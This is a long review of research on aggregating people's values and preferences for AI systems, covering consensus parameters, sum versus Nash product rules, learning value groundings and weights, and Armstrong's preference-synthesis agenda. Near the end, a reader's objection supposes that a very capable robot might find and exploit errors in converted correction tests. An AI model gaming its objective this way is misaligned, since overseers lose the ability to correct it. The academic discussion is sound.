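In Lera-Leri and colleagues' method, a policymaker chooses p and so could decide whether the consensus supports an action. With influence weighted by population, the European consensus gives same-sex parenting an overall score of 0.11 for p = 1, but −0.03 for p = 2 and −0.12 for infinite p.

In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Trevorrow and Ajmeri try to take the choice of p away from the policymaker. They derive p from people's preferences between utilitarianism and egalitarianism, then use it to combine people's values. They point out that a person's principle can work against their own values. For example, a committed utilitarian may dislike some of the policies that a utilitarian procedure selects.

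They tested the method on answers from 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey. The values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the action was a social benefit scheme covering the whole European Union. They measured support for egalitarianism with a question about whether a fair society should have only small differences in living standards, and counted disagreement as support for utilitarianism. This is a poor substitute for asking about p, because someone may want equal incomes and still think that the median view should prevail when people disagree about tradition.

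A deeper problem is that the procedure for finding p, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe it, responds to how preferences are spread out but not to which principle most people prefer. It combines the countries' preferences about principles using p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result hardly changes, averages all the results, and chooses the p whose result is closest to that average. Suppose three countries support egalitarianism to degrees of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If each reversed its view, the degrees would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Every result and the average would be reversed in the same way, so the procedure would choose the same p.

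The survey data gave a p of 2.5. Trevorrow and Ajmeri compared the resulting consensus with four others and counted each country as voting for the one closest to its own value system:

| Method | Votes |
|---|---|
| p chosen from people's principles (2.5) | 10 |
| Transition point (2.2) | 7 |
| p = 1 | 4 |
| p = 10, standing in for infinity | 1 |
| A method that uses several values of p at once | 1 |

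The countries were choosing between nearly identical results. The consensus weight on traditionalism ranged only from 0.35 to 0.37, and support for the benefit scheme from −0.02 to 0. The transition point was also closer to the countries' value systems, with a median distance of 0.062 compared with 0.114. It won the most votes in seven of eight further tests with invented preferences about principles. Trevorrow and Ajmeri conclude that their method does best when people's principles closely match their values.

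Asking people to choose a principle would also give them a reason to misreport. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that someone who expects to be in the minority could pretend to be more egalitarian to protect their own values. For their test, they assume nobody does this.

Another possibility, which Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest as future work, is to find communities of people with similar value systems, form a consensus within each, and then combine the results. This would at least show when the population is divided into camps. In the earlier example, the people with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 might form one community with a consensus of 0.15, and the person with 0.9 would form another. Averaging the two communities equally gives 0.525, while weighting them by size gives 0.4, as before. Somebody would still have to decide how much influence each community gets.

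### Do people prefer the largest sum or the largest product?

Researchers can also show people the results of different rules and ask which they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, did this for two rules for combining the utilities of different groups. The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum of utilities. The other rule picks the option with the largest product, called the Nash product. Moore and colleagues use it to represent contractualism, the view that a decision should be one everybody could agree to.

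Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. The first has the larger sum, 11 to 10, but the second has the larger product, 25 to 10. A very low utility for one person reduces the product a great deal, so the rule tends to favour options that leave nobody far behind. (If the groups differ in size, the rule raises each group's utility to a power that reflects its size.)

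The product also avoids part of the problem of interpersonal comparison. If the second person's utilities were multiplied by ten, which changes only the units, the options would be (10, 10) and (5, 50). The sum would now favour the second option, 55 to 20, whereas the product favours the second option on either scale. But the product's ranking depends on where zero is. If everyone's utility were 20 points higher, the options would be (30, 21) and (25, 25), and the first would have the larger product, 630 to 625.

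In the experiment, American adults recruited online imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or reduce the cost of a visit, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one case, the average cost of a visit would fall by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
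|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, and the product favours proposal three. The researchers chose 18 cases in which the two rules disagreed and presented each in all four settings. They collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts whose areas represented the sums, three-dimensional blocks whose volumes represented the products, or both.

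| | With charts or blocks | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the largest product | 67–76% | 54% |
| Chose the largest sum | 11–18% | 17% |
| Chose the remaining proposal | 12–16% | 29% |

People preferred the product to the sum under every condition, even though one kind of chart was designed to show the sums. The results for participants who saw only the numbers are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of these participants chose it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent of those who had visual aids. Random choices would give 33 per cent.

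Moore and colleagues also compared the product with Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off group, and with a sum minus a penalty for inequality. When the rules disagreed, participants again preferred the product. With a well-chosen penalty, the adjusted sum made the same choices as the product in every case, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

The results are good evidence that people reject adding up dollars or minutes, but weaker evidence that they reject utilitarianism, because dollars and minutes are not utilities. A saving of $101 is probably not worth 101 times as much to a patient as a saving of $1. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the amount saved, the option with the largest total wellbeing is always the one with the largest product of the amounts, as Moore and colleagues note in mathematical terms. Using natural logarithms, savings of $10 and $1 give a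 total of 2.30, while two savings of $5 give 3.22. A participant who chose the equal split could therefore be a contractualist, or a utilitarian who thinks the first few dollars matter most. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each saving is worth to the person who receives it.

The two rules disagree less often outside the experiment. Moore and colleagues found disagreements in 89 of 12,600 cases based on Moral Machine data, or 0.7 per cent. In Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them, they found disagreements in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or 1.5 per cent, although the figure is given as 15 in their table.

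They gave the same task to several language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of how to calculate the sum or the product. GPT-4, the best of them, favoured the product more strongly than people did. In cases like the one above, where both rules gave the same answer, it chose that answer significantly more often than chance only if it had the description of the product. With more varied numbers, it beat chance under every condition. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models did worse. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the results describe the systems of that time.

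### When one moral theory dominates the sum

The same choice between a sum and a product arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Baum and Slavkovik's method of adding weighted scores can favor the less probable theory because that theory uses larger numbers. Philosophers call this fanaticism when the favored theory is very improbable.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 99 per cent to a theory that scores option A at 10 and option B at 5, and 1 per cent to a theory that scores A at 1 and B at 1,000:

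| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by probability | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91 | 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95 |
| Product, with probabilities as powers | 10^0.99 × 1^0.01 = 9.77 | 5^0.99 × 1,000^0.01 = 5.27 |

The sum follows the theory the person almost entirely rejects, while the product follows the one they believe. According to Moore and colleagues, philosophers disagree about which is better. Newberry and Ord argue for an approach to moral uncertainty based on agreement and note that the product shares many of its virtues. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the product too conservative and defend the sum.

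The product limits the influence of very high scores but is sensitive to very low ones. If option A scored zero under the improbable theory, its product would also be zero, so a theory with a probability of 1 per cent would be enough to rule A out. Moore and colleagues avoid this by requiring every utility to be at least 1. This minimum was easy to justify in their health survey, where the worst outcome for a group was a small improvement. Moral theories have no such natural minimum, so whoever chooses one also decides how easily an unlikely theory can rule out an option.

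## Learning what each value means from people's comparisons

Lera-Leri and colleagues took the meaning of each value from survey questions about something else, and as a result divorce came out as promoting religiosity in Denmark. A research group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has since tried to learn these meanings from comparisons. Its methods require data on both which of two options a person would choose and which does more for a particular value, such as comfort.

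### Two layers of utility

The group's models have the same two layers as Lera-Leri and colleagues' value systems, a grounding and a weight for each value. An option's utility is again the weighted sum:

utility = w₁ × A₁(option) + w₂ × A₂(option) + …

Here A₁, the grounding for the first value, measures how far the option promotes that value, and w₁ is the value's weight. The weights add up to one.

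Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver with two routes. The city route is a little quicker, but the motorway uses much less fuel. The groundings are negative because time and fuel are costs. The table adds a second driver, who is in more of a hurry:

| | City route | Motorway |
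|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (time) | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability (fuel) | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Utility for the hurried driver (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | −1.82 | −2.01 |
| Utility for the original driver (weights 0.67 and 0.33) | −1.87 | −1.80 |

The original driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the motorway, because the routes differ much more in fuel than in time. Only drivers who give efficiency a weight above 0.73 take the city route.

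Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that these results depend on the units. If the efficiency numbers were twice as large, the original driver's weights would favour the city route. So saying that someone cares twice as much about efficiency means little until the grounding is fixed.

### Tying a value to something a computer can check

One way to set what a value means in practice is to write down a definition. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compared definitions of values from social psychology and kept the idea most of them share, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable. Their model gives an abstract value its concrete meaning through a property that a computer can check.

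For example, in an app for a mutual aid community, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. In a community that supports older people, it might mean that the volunteers share the work equally. Suppose Rosa, who is 82, asks for six hours of help in a week and volunteers none, and three neighbours give her two hours each. That week is unfair by the first definition but perfectly fair by the second.

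Osman and d'Inverno have used the model with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to define four values of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Anyone can inspect such a definition and object to it, but whoever writes it could still choose a property that most of the community would not recognise as fairness.

### Learning a scale of well-being

People's judgements can also determine the grounding. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ETHICS benchmark, whose utility task is an early example for a single value, well-being. Crowd workers ranked short descriptions of everyday situations by how pleasant each situation would be for the person in it. Language models then learned to score each description, with higher scores for more pleasant situations.

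Training minimises a ranking loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the workers' ranking. Suppose the workers prefer a picnic in the sun to one in the rain, and the model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The probability of the workers' ranking is then 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, so training would push the scores towards the workers' order.

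The best model ranked about 82 per cent of pairs correctly on the ordinary test and 67 per cent on a harder one; guessing would give 50 per cent on either. The models tested date from 2020 or earlier, and far stronger language models have since replaced them.

The researchers removed items on which people disagreed. The scores therefore measure how well a model learned judgements that most of the workers shared, not how it would behave where people find different things pleasant. The model also ranks situations only by well-being, without weighing well-being against honesty or fairness.

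### Groups among Swiss train passengers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) jointly learned what each value means and how much weight people give it. They also divided people into groups with different weights instead of looking for one consensus.

The choices came from a Swiss survey in which 388 passengers each said nine times which of two train routes they would take. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

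The researchers worked out the comparisons for each value from the routes instead of getting them from the passengers. They counted the faster route as better for time and the cheaper one as better for cost. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of pairs where one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter interval, they left the comfort comparison to the model.

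All passengers share one set of groundings, which neural networks calculate from the four route features. The algorithm assigns each passenger to the group whose weights reproduce most of their choices, then adjusts the groundings and weights to fit the choices better. A penalty grows whenever the groundings contradict the comparisons for each value, so those comparisons take priority. The algorithm repeats these steps, sometimes adding or removing a group at random to escape a poor solution.

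To compare solutions, the researchers divided the smallest share of route pairs on which any two groups disagree by the average share of choices that the groups fail to reproduce. This score rewards distinct groups that fit their members well. It was highest for two groups, but two groups reproduced only 81.5 per cent of choices, hardly better than the 80.7 per cent for a single group. The researchers therefore preferred three, which reproduced 84.5 per cent:

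| Passengers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The improvement from one group to three may be partly due to how fit was measured. The algorithm uses a passenger's nine choices both to pick their group and to measure how well it fits, and the researchers describe no held-out test. A passenger who chose by tossing a coin would, on average, match the best-fitting of three unrelated groups on about 64 per cent of choices.

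Better evidence for the groups comes from information the algorithm did not use. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group, compared with 9 per cent of all passengers. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the cost group, compared with 8 per cent overall, but that is only about six people instead of the expected three.

The link with business travel makes the groups more believable as descriptions of how people chose, but it also raises doubt about whether the weights represent a person's values. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has little reason to look at the price, and might choose quite differently on a personal trip. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest future work on value systems that adapt to the context.

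### Confusing what a value means with how much it counts

Suppose a passenger always takes a slower train that has tables. She may give comfort a high weight, or she may care only about efficiency and count an hour of work at a table as an hour saved. Her choices are the same either way, so we cannot infer which is true from a model fitted only to her choices.

Even the names of the values are arbitrary in such a model. Swapping the groundings for time and cost, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons for each value prevent this swap because they show which grounding should favour the faster route.

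The Swiss study shows how much a model can gain by changing what the values mean. Here are four ways of fitting a single group:

| Method | Choices reproduced | Comparisons for each value reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the choices and ignore the values | 96.4% | About half or fewer |
| Give the values a small, fixed priority | 89.5% | 64–95% |
| Learn both layers together, with values first | 80.7% | 100% |
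| Fix the groundings, then learn the weights | 75.0% | 100% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the top row that people's utilities are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. They may be right, but memorisation could also explain part of the result, because the networks have roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices and each passenger judged different pairs of routes. Testing the networks on held-out choices would have shown how much of the 96.4 per cent reflects a real pattern.

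The perfect scores in the last column also do not show that the model learned what passengers mean by comfort, because the networks only had to rediscover rules that the researchers had written. For one large group, the model put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this was because they had left comfort open in 28 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the comfort network could favour whichever route people tended to choose, even if they chose it for its price. The group may therefore care partly about something other than comfort.

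### Why the order on each value is not enough

The difference between the last two rows of the table has a mathematical explanation, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate with three options. Suppose a passenger ranks three trains A, C, B for comfort and B, C, A for cost, and would choose A first, then B, then C. Two groundings that agree with both rankings are:

| | Comfort and cost, first grounding | Comfort and cost, second grounding |
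|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| C | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

With weights of 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on cost, the first grounding gives A, B and C utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches the passenger's choices. Under the second grounding, no weights match those choices, because A beats B only if comfort has more than half the weight, and C then beats B too.

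A method that fixes the groundings first could choose the second one and then fail to represent this passenger. Learning both layers together avoids this because the passenger's overall choices help determine the size of the numbers. But those choices also help determine what comfort means, so a different set of passengers could have given it a different meaning.

### Asking how much better an option is

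The 2026 paper with the driver's two routes instead gets the sizes from experts, who judge how much more one option promotes a value than another. They give each judgement as a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a difference between the options. If the city route and the motorway differ by 0.3 in efficiency, the correct judgement is 0.574, because ln(0.574/0.426) is 0.3. For their difference of 0.8 in sustainability, it is 0.690. These numbers express the strength of a judgement rather than how often someone picks an option.

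Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a perfect fit to such judgements recovers each option's true number on that value, apart from a constant added to all of them. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through a chain. The constant does not change which option has the higher utility, so one can then keep the groundings fixed while looking for the weights.

Few people could give a figure like 0.574 when asked, so the researchers suggest having them rate each option on a scale and converting the ratings. A 4 against a 3 would become 0.73. This sets the units partly by convention, because it treats one point on the comfort scale as equal to one point on the sustainability scale. If a person uses the whole scale for comfort but only the middle of it for sustainability, their groundings would exaggerate comfort, and their fitted weights would have to compensate.

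### Recovering weights from behaviour

After learning the groundings, the method estimates each agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behavior. It starts with a guess at the weights, predicts how an agent with those weights would act, and compares this with what the agent does. It then adjusts the weights until the two match.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this only on simulated firefighters, who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. The researchers wrote the true groundings themselves and made every agent choose by a weighted sum. They also gave the algorithm each agent's exact decision rule, whereas a real study would have only a sample of trips.

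Under these favourable conditions, the method recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. It did less well with some of the drivers' weights:

| True weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency | Learned weights | Route comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 | 95.0% |

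The driver in the bottom row does not care about sustainability but gets a learned weight of 0.15 on it. An agent with the learned weights takes almost the same routes as the driver, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. The groundings here were almost perfect, so better ones would not help. The researcher would need to see the driver choose between a fast route and one that saves fuel. Without that comparison, the researcher could wrongly report that this driver values sustainability, even though the model predicts the driver's routes very well.

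### Groups in simulated societies

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the Swiss study's method to sequences of decisions. The algorithm first learns groundings and groups from a fixed set of comparisons. It then trains software to act on each group's utility function and repeatedly collects the agents' comparisons of new sequences of actions.

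All the agents were again simulated. There were 15 firefighters with five different value systems, and 28 users of a self-driving car with fourteen. The car had to balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort. This time the researchers held out half of each agent's original comparisons for testing:

| | Firefighters: overall preferences | Firefighters: each value | Car users: overall preferences | Car users: each value |
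|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 method | 91.5% | 86% | 77.1% | 63–78% |
| An earlier method that does not learn groups | 92.2% | 86–92% | 89.0% | 65–88% |
| The new method | 96.8% | 95–97% | 90.8% | 75–89% |

The new method usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of car users. Merging the car users' fourteen value systems into so few groups reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that many of the fourteen lead to similar preferences.

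For the car users, the learned grounding was least accurate on comfort, where it contradicted a quarter of the held-out comparisons, although the model predicted 91 per cent of overall preferences. A designer who checked only the overall figure would not notice that the model was often wrong about which journey was more comfortable. That would matter if the designer later used the same grounding for passengers who care more about comfort.

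With the published settings, each simulated firefighter compares about 88,000 pairs of action sequences, overall and on each value, which is far more feedback than people could give. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer comparisons.

### When people mean different things by a value

The Swiss study and both 2026 papers assume that everyone in a society means nearly the same thing by each value, so that people differ only in the weights they give the values. This makes different people's weights comparable, but it can misrepresent anyone who understands a value differently. For example, if most mourners wear black, the shared grounding will count black as respectful, and a mourner who wears white out of respect will seem to care little about respect.

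Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. Osman and d'Inverno's example suggests that it could also fail within a single neighbourhood, if older residents and volunteers have different ideas of fairness.

A survey could test the assumption by asking each person which of two options they would choose and which does more for a given value. If many of one person's answers about fairness contradicted the shared grounding, researchers would know that this person meant something else by the word, and could avoid mistaking the difference for a low weight on fairness. The Swiss data could not reveal such disagreements, because the researchers applied the same rules to all 388 passengers.

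## Synthesising one person's preferences into a utility function

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could learn how much weight a passenger gives to time, cost and comfort because they had already decided that those three values mattered. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, published a much more ambitious research agenda. He wanted a procedure that would combine all of one person's preferences at a given moment, including conflicting preferences and preferences about their own character, into a single utility function for a powerful AI system to act on.

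### Why behaviour is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a person's utilities cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone if they are not perfectly rational. Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees only the combined result.

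Suppose Tom plays draughts with his young daughter and always loses. Here are four explanations:

| What Tom wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To lose | He always finds the best move for his purpose |
| To win | He always finds the worst move for his purpose |
| To win | He plays fairly well but overlooks some threats |
| Nothing in particular | He moves by habit |

All four can fit every move Tom has made and every move he would make in any other position, so watching more games does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that picking the simplest explanation does not help either.

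Suppose the shortest description of how Tom would move in every position takes 1,000 bits. An explanation that reproduces his moves is itself a description of them, so it can't be noticeably shorter than 1,000 bits. The explanation that Tom wants to make exactly these moves, and always does what he wants, takes only a few bits more. So does the explanation that he hates making exactly these moves and always does what he hates most. The sensible explanation in the third row isn't noticeably shorter than either, and it may be longer because it has to separate Tom's aim from his mistakes.

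The random utility models described earlier avoid this problem by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer. This assumption is reasonable for a choice between two trains, but it fails for a gambler who keeps betting and wishes he didn't. A researcher cannot tell from choice data alone whether the assumption holds.

### Preferences inside a mental model

Armstrong's answer is to look at how people think as well as how they act. If Tom pictures his daughter winning and prefers that picture to one of her losing, he has what Armstrong calls a partial preference. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person holds it.

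Nothing about Tom's brain proves that these comparisons are his real preferences. Armstrong chooses to count them as such, and he calls this a normative assumption. The assumption gets around the result about behaviour because two people who act identically can still have different thoughts.

The procedure also has to determine what those thoughts refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong would approach this empirically, by finding the features of the world that a pattern in the brain best predicts. He would also use the ideas that people associate with a concept. A preference for "natural" products may make no sense in an unfamiliar future, but people often associate the word with products that are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply.

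At any moment a person has very few such comparisons in mind. Asking questions would produce more, but a question can also create a new preference. Armstrong therefore counts only the answers to "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions that do not put the person in an unusual state of mind or lead them through a long argument. Nobody could ask enough of these questions, so the AI would have to predict most of the answers. Questions about extreme situations, such as what people would owe to plants if plants were conscious, count for less.

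The procedure corrects factual mistakes. Suppose a woman wants to date a man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The procedure would record preferences for happiness and respect, and if she were wrong about the man, the AI would steer her away from him. This is worrying if she simply wants him and only gave the other reasons afterwards. The procedure does not correct moral faults, so a bigoted or selfish person's utility function will reflect their bigotry or selfishness.

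### From comparisons to one function

The next step groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general preference against violence and theft, which applies in every possible world but ignores everything else the person cares about. Armstrong expected ordinary machine learning to do this step, since it already groups similar items and generalises from examples.

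The procedure then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong did not worry much about contradictory preferences, because he thought a weighted sum would usually produce a compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

He later found that plain addition goes wrong. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* uses five partial preferences with a weight of 1. The person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E. Under plain addition, each of these gives half a point to the preferred option and takes half a point from the other:

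| | Plain addition | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

A and B tie, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. B ties because it beat two options that nobody compared with A, and one more win over a weak option would put it ahead. Irrelevant options can change a Borda count in a similar way.

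The revised rule treats each weight as a target for the distance between two options. For simple comparisons like these, it looks for the utilities U that minimise the sum, over all the partial preferences, of

w × (w − (U(preferred option) − U(other option)))²

In the example, the preferences for A over B and for B over C suggest a distance of 2 between A and C, while the direct comparison suggests 1. The rule assigns a distance of 1.33.

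The weight w appears twice in this formula, first as the importance of meeting the target and then as the target itself. Armstrong argues that in humans the two generally go together. They can differ, though. A judge may think one sentence only slightly fairer than another and still be quite unwilling to see the order reversed. The formula would let stronger preferences easily override hers.

### A robot with muddled preferences

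*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts objects from a conveyor belt into bins. The objects are "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes). The robot's preferences overlap and do not quite agree. Take these weights for its preferences about where a rube should be:

| Partial preference | Weight |
|---|---|
| In the rube bin rather than the blegg bin | 20 |
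| In the rube bin rather than on the floor | 12 |
| On the floor rather than in the blegg bin | 12 |

Let a rube on the floor have a utility of 0, a rube in the right bin x, and a rube in the wrong bin −x. The first preference asks for a distance of 20 between the bins, which makes x 10. The other two make it 12. The revised rule minimises

20 × (20 − 2x)² + 24 × (12 − x)²

and the minimum is at x = 10.46. The robot cares less about bleggs. If each of its weights for them is lower by 3, a blegg in the right bin has a utility of 8.60.

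The robot also dislikes seeing objects move along the belt towards the exit, and it slightly prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt. The matching preference for bleggs is so weak that it vanishes, which leaves no preference linking bleggs on the belt to bleggs anywhere else. In such cases the method gives both sets of situations the same average utility. Suppose the belt has four positions, each worse than the one before by 1, and leaving the room is worse by another 1. The five utilities are then 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the robot would rather have a blegg at the start of the belt than on the floor, a preference it never had. Armstrong accepts that these values look odd, and uses the next step to remove them.

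That step brings in meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The robot thinks that only the preferences involving bins should matter, and that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. Meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. The first of these removes the belt preferences completely, as long as it has at least as much weight as they do. The second moves the weights for rubes and bleggs towards each other:

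| Weight of the symmetry meta-preference | Rube weights | Blegg weights | Utility of a rube in the right bin | Utility of a blegg in the right bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 12, 12 | 17, 9, 9 | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| 1 | 19, 11, 11 | 18, 10, 10 | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| 1.5 | 18.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 18.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

A vague wish to be fair to bleggs therefore does not override strong feelings about rubes. Armstrong lets each meta-preference refer only to preferences below it, because a preference such as "ignore all simple rules" would otherwise apply to itself.

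Meta-preferences can also concern the procedure. The robot gives slightly different answers when someone rewords a question, and it might want to reduce each weight by the standard deviation of those answers. If the standard deviations for rubes were 3, 1 and 1, the weights of 19, 11 and 11 would fall to 16, 10 and 10, and the utility of a rube in the right bin would fall from 9.84 to 8.48. The final function takes a weighted average of the two results. If this meta-preference has a weight of 1 and the standard procedure a default weight of 3, the final utility is 9.50. With a default weight of 1, it is 9.16. The robot's preferences do not determine this default, so the designer has to choose it.

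Some preferences concern who does something as well as what gets done. Armstrong calls these identity preferences. For example, before work starts, the robot does not mind whether it or a second robot sorts the objects. Halfway through, it turns out to want at least as much credit as the other robot. One utility function with this behaviour is the smaller of the robot's own score and the average of both scores. If the robot has 4 points and the other has 10, the utility rises only if the robot itself scores the next point. Armstrong suggests combining some identity preferences with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so that plenty of one thing cannot easily make up for the lack of another.

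The toy model also shows that the same preferences can be extended to new situations in different ways. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a rube, or put it in one of two spare bins. A purple icosahedron is halfway in colour between a rube and a blegg. This robot pays more attention to sharp edges than to overall shape, so it counts the icosahedron as closer to a rube, but another robot with the same preferences about rubes and bleggs could count it as a blegg.

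### How far Armstrong tested it

Armstrong worked out the robot example by hand. He invented the robot's preferences, added some noise, and then assumed that machine learning would recognise it as noise. He says this step would benefit most from a real learning system.

Armstrong (2020) then tried the idea on himself in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, by ranking ten Star Wars films. He started from a few firm opinions, such as that *The Empire Strikes Back* is excellent and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. He compared the others on features like their characters and emotional arcs, and then removed the cycles in his preferences. Two pairs of films remained almost impossible to separate.

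Armstrong's ranking of ten films did not exist before he constructed it, and he thought he would have produced a substantially different one in another mood. He took this as evidence for his view that people's preferences have to be constructed and that there is no single correct result. He expected an AI to do this more systematically and so get a more stable answer. But if one person's ranking of ten films depends on their mood, a function covering everything they value could depend on it too.

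The trial made him less sure about meta-preferences. He had found three candidates: not wanting circular preferences, preferring criteria he could defend in public, and wanting to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The second had been partly subconscious, and the third looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed more work.

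Neither demonstration tested predictions of a person's held-out choices, compared repeated runs of the procedure, or checked whether anyone other than Armstrong accepted the result. They show that a person can carry out the steps on paper, but give almost no evidence that the steps would produce a function faithful to a real person's values.

### Combining several people's functions

The agenda covers only one person's preferences, but Armstrong discussed how different people's utility functions might be combined. The simplest option is to weight each person's function by some measure of intensity and add the results, which requires interpersonal comparison. He worried that this could give a majority too much power, because many people have strong preferences about how others live.

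Suppose 90 villagers each want everybody to attend the village church, with a strength of 1. The other ten want to stay at home, with a strength of 5 each. Armstrong considers three ways to treat such preferences:

| Rule | For making the ten attend | For letting them stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | 90 | 50 |
| Ignore all preferences about other people | 0 | 50 |
| Ignore only preferences that others should suffer | 90 | 50 |

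The second rule protects the ten, but it also discards the wish that strangers should have basic rights and live free from oppression. Armstrong leans towards the third rule, which would allow punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not punishment for abstract justice. He thinks people might agree to it in a negotiation, since most care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. He admits that the distinction is hard to make, for example between wanting higher status for oneself and wanting others to have lower status.

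The third rule does not protect the ten villagers if the majority sincerely believes that church would do them good. Armstrong also mentions adding fixed protections such as human rights, which would help here, but they would come from the designers or a prior agreement, not from the villagers' utility functions.

### Objections and replies

Readers of the agenda raised several problems in the online discussion, and Armstrong answered many of them. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but could not see how to extend that preference to all possible worlds. Doing so would require a way to tell whether any given physical system contained a mind having a good experience, and the reader doubted that standard machine learning could solve such a hard philosophical problem. He suggested studying how people reason philosophically, in the hope of teaching an AI to do the same.

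Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet. He said the difficulty belonged to symbol grounding, an earlier step, and wondered whether preferences had to cover every situation before the procedure combined them. The problem does fit better under symbol grounding, but it is no easier there. The procedure still needs an answer before an AI can act on this preference in a world unlike ours.

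A second reader liked the agenda but was not convinced that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose an engineer wants a robot that accepts correction, and the engineer has a test that scores decision procedures by how well they accept it. A utility function scores states of the world, so the engineer would have to convert the test into scores for those states before the robot could use it. Each conversion can introduce errors that a very capable robot might find and exploit.

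Armstrong favours utility functions because they are stable and portable. He expects an agent's inconsistent preferences to change until they become consistent, and would rather start from an adequate utility function than let the preferences drift towards an unknown one. Designers can also transfer a utility function to another agent or situation more easily than other kinds of goal. These engineering reasons would justify giving an AI a utility function even if no such function represents a person well.

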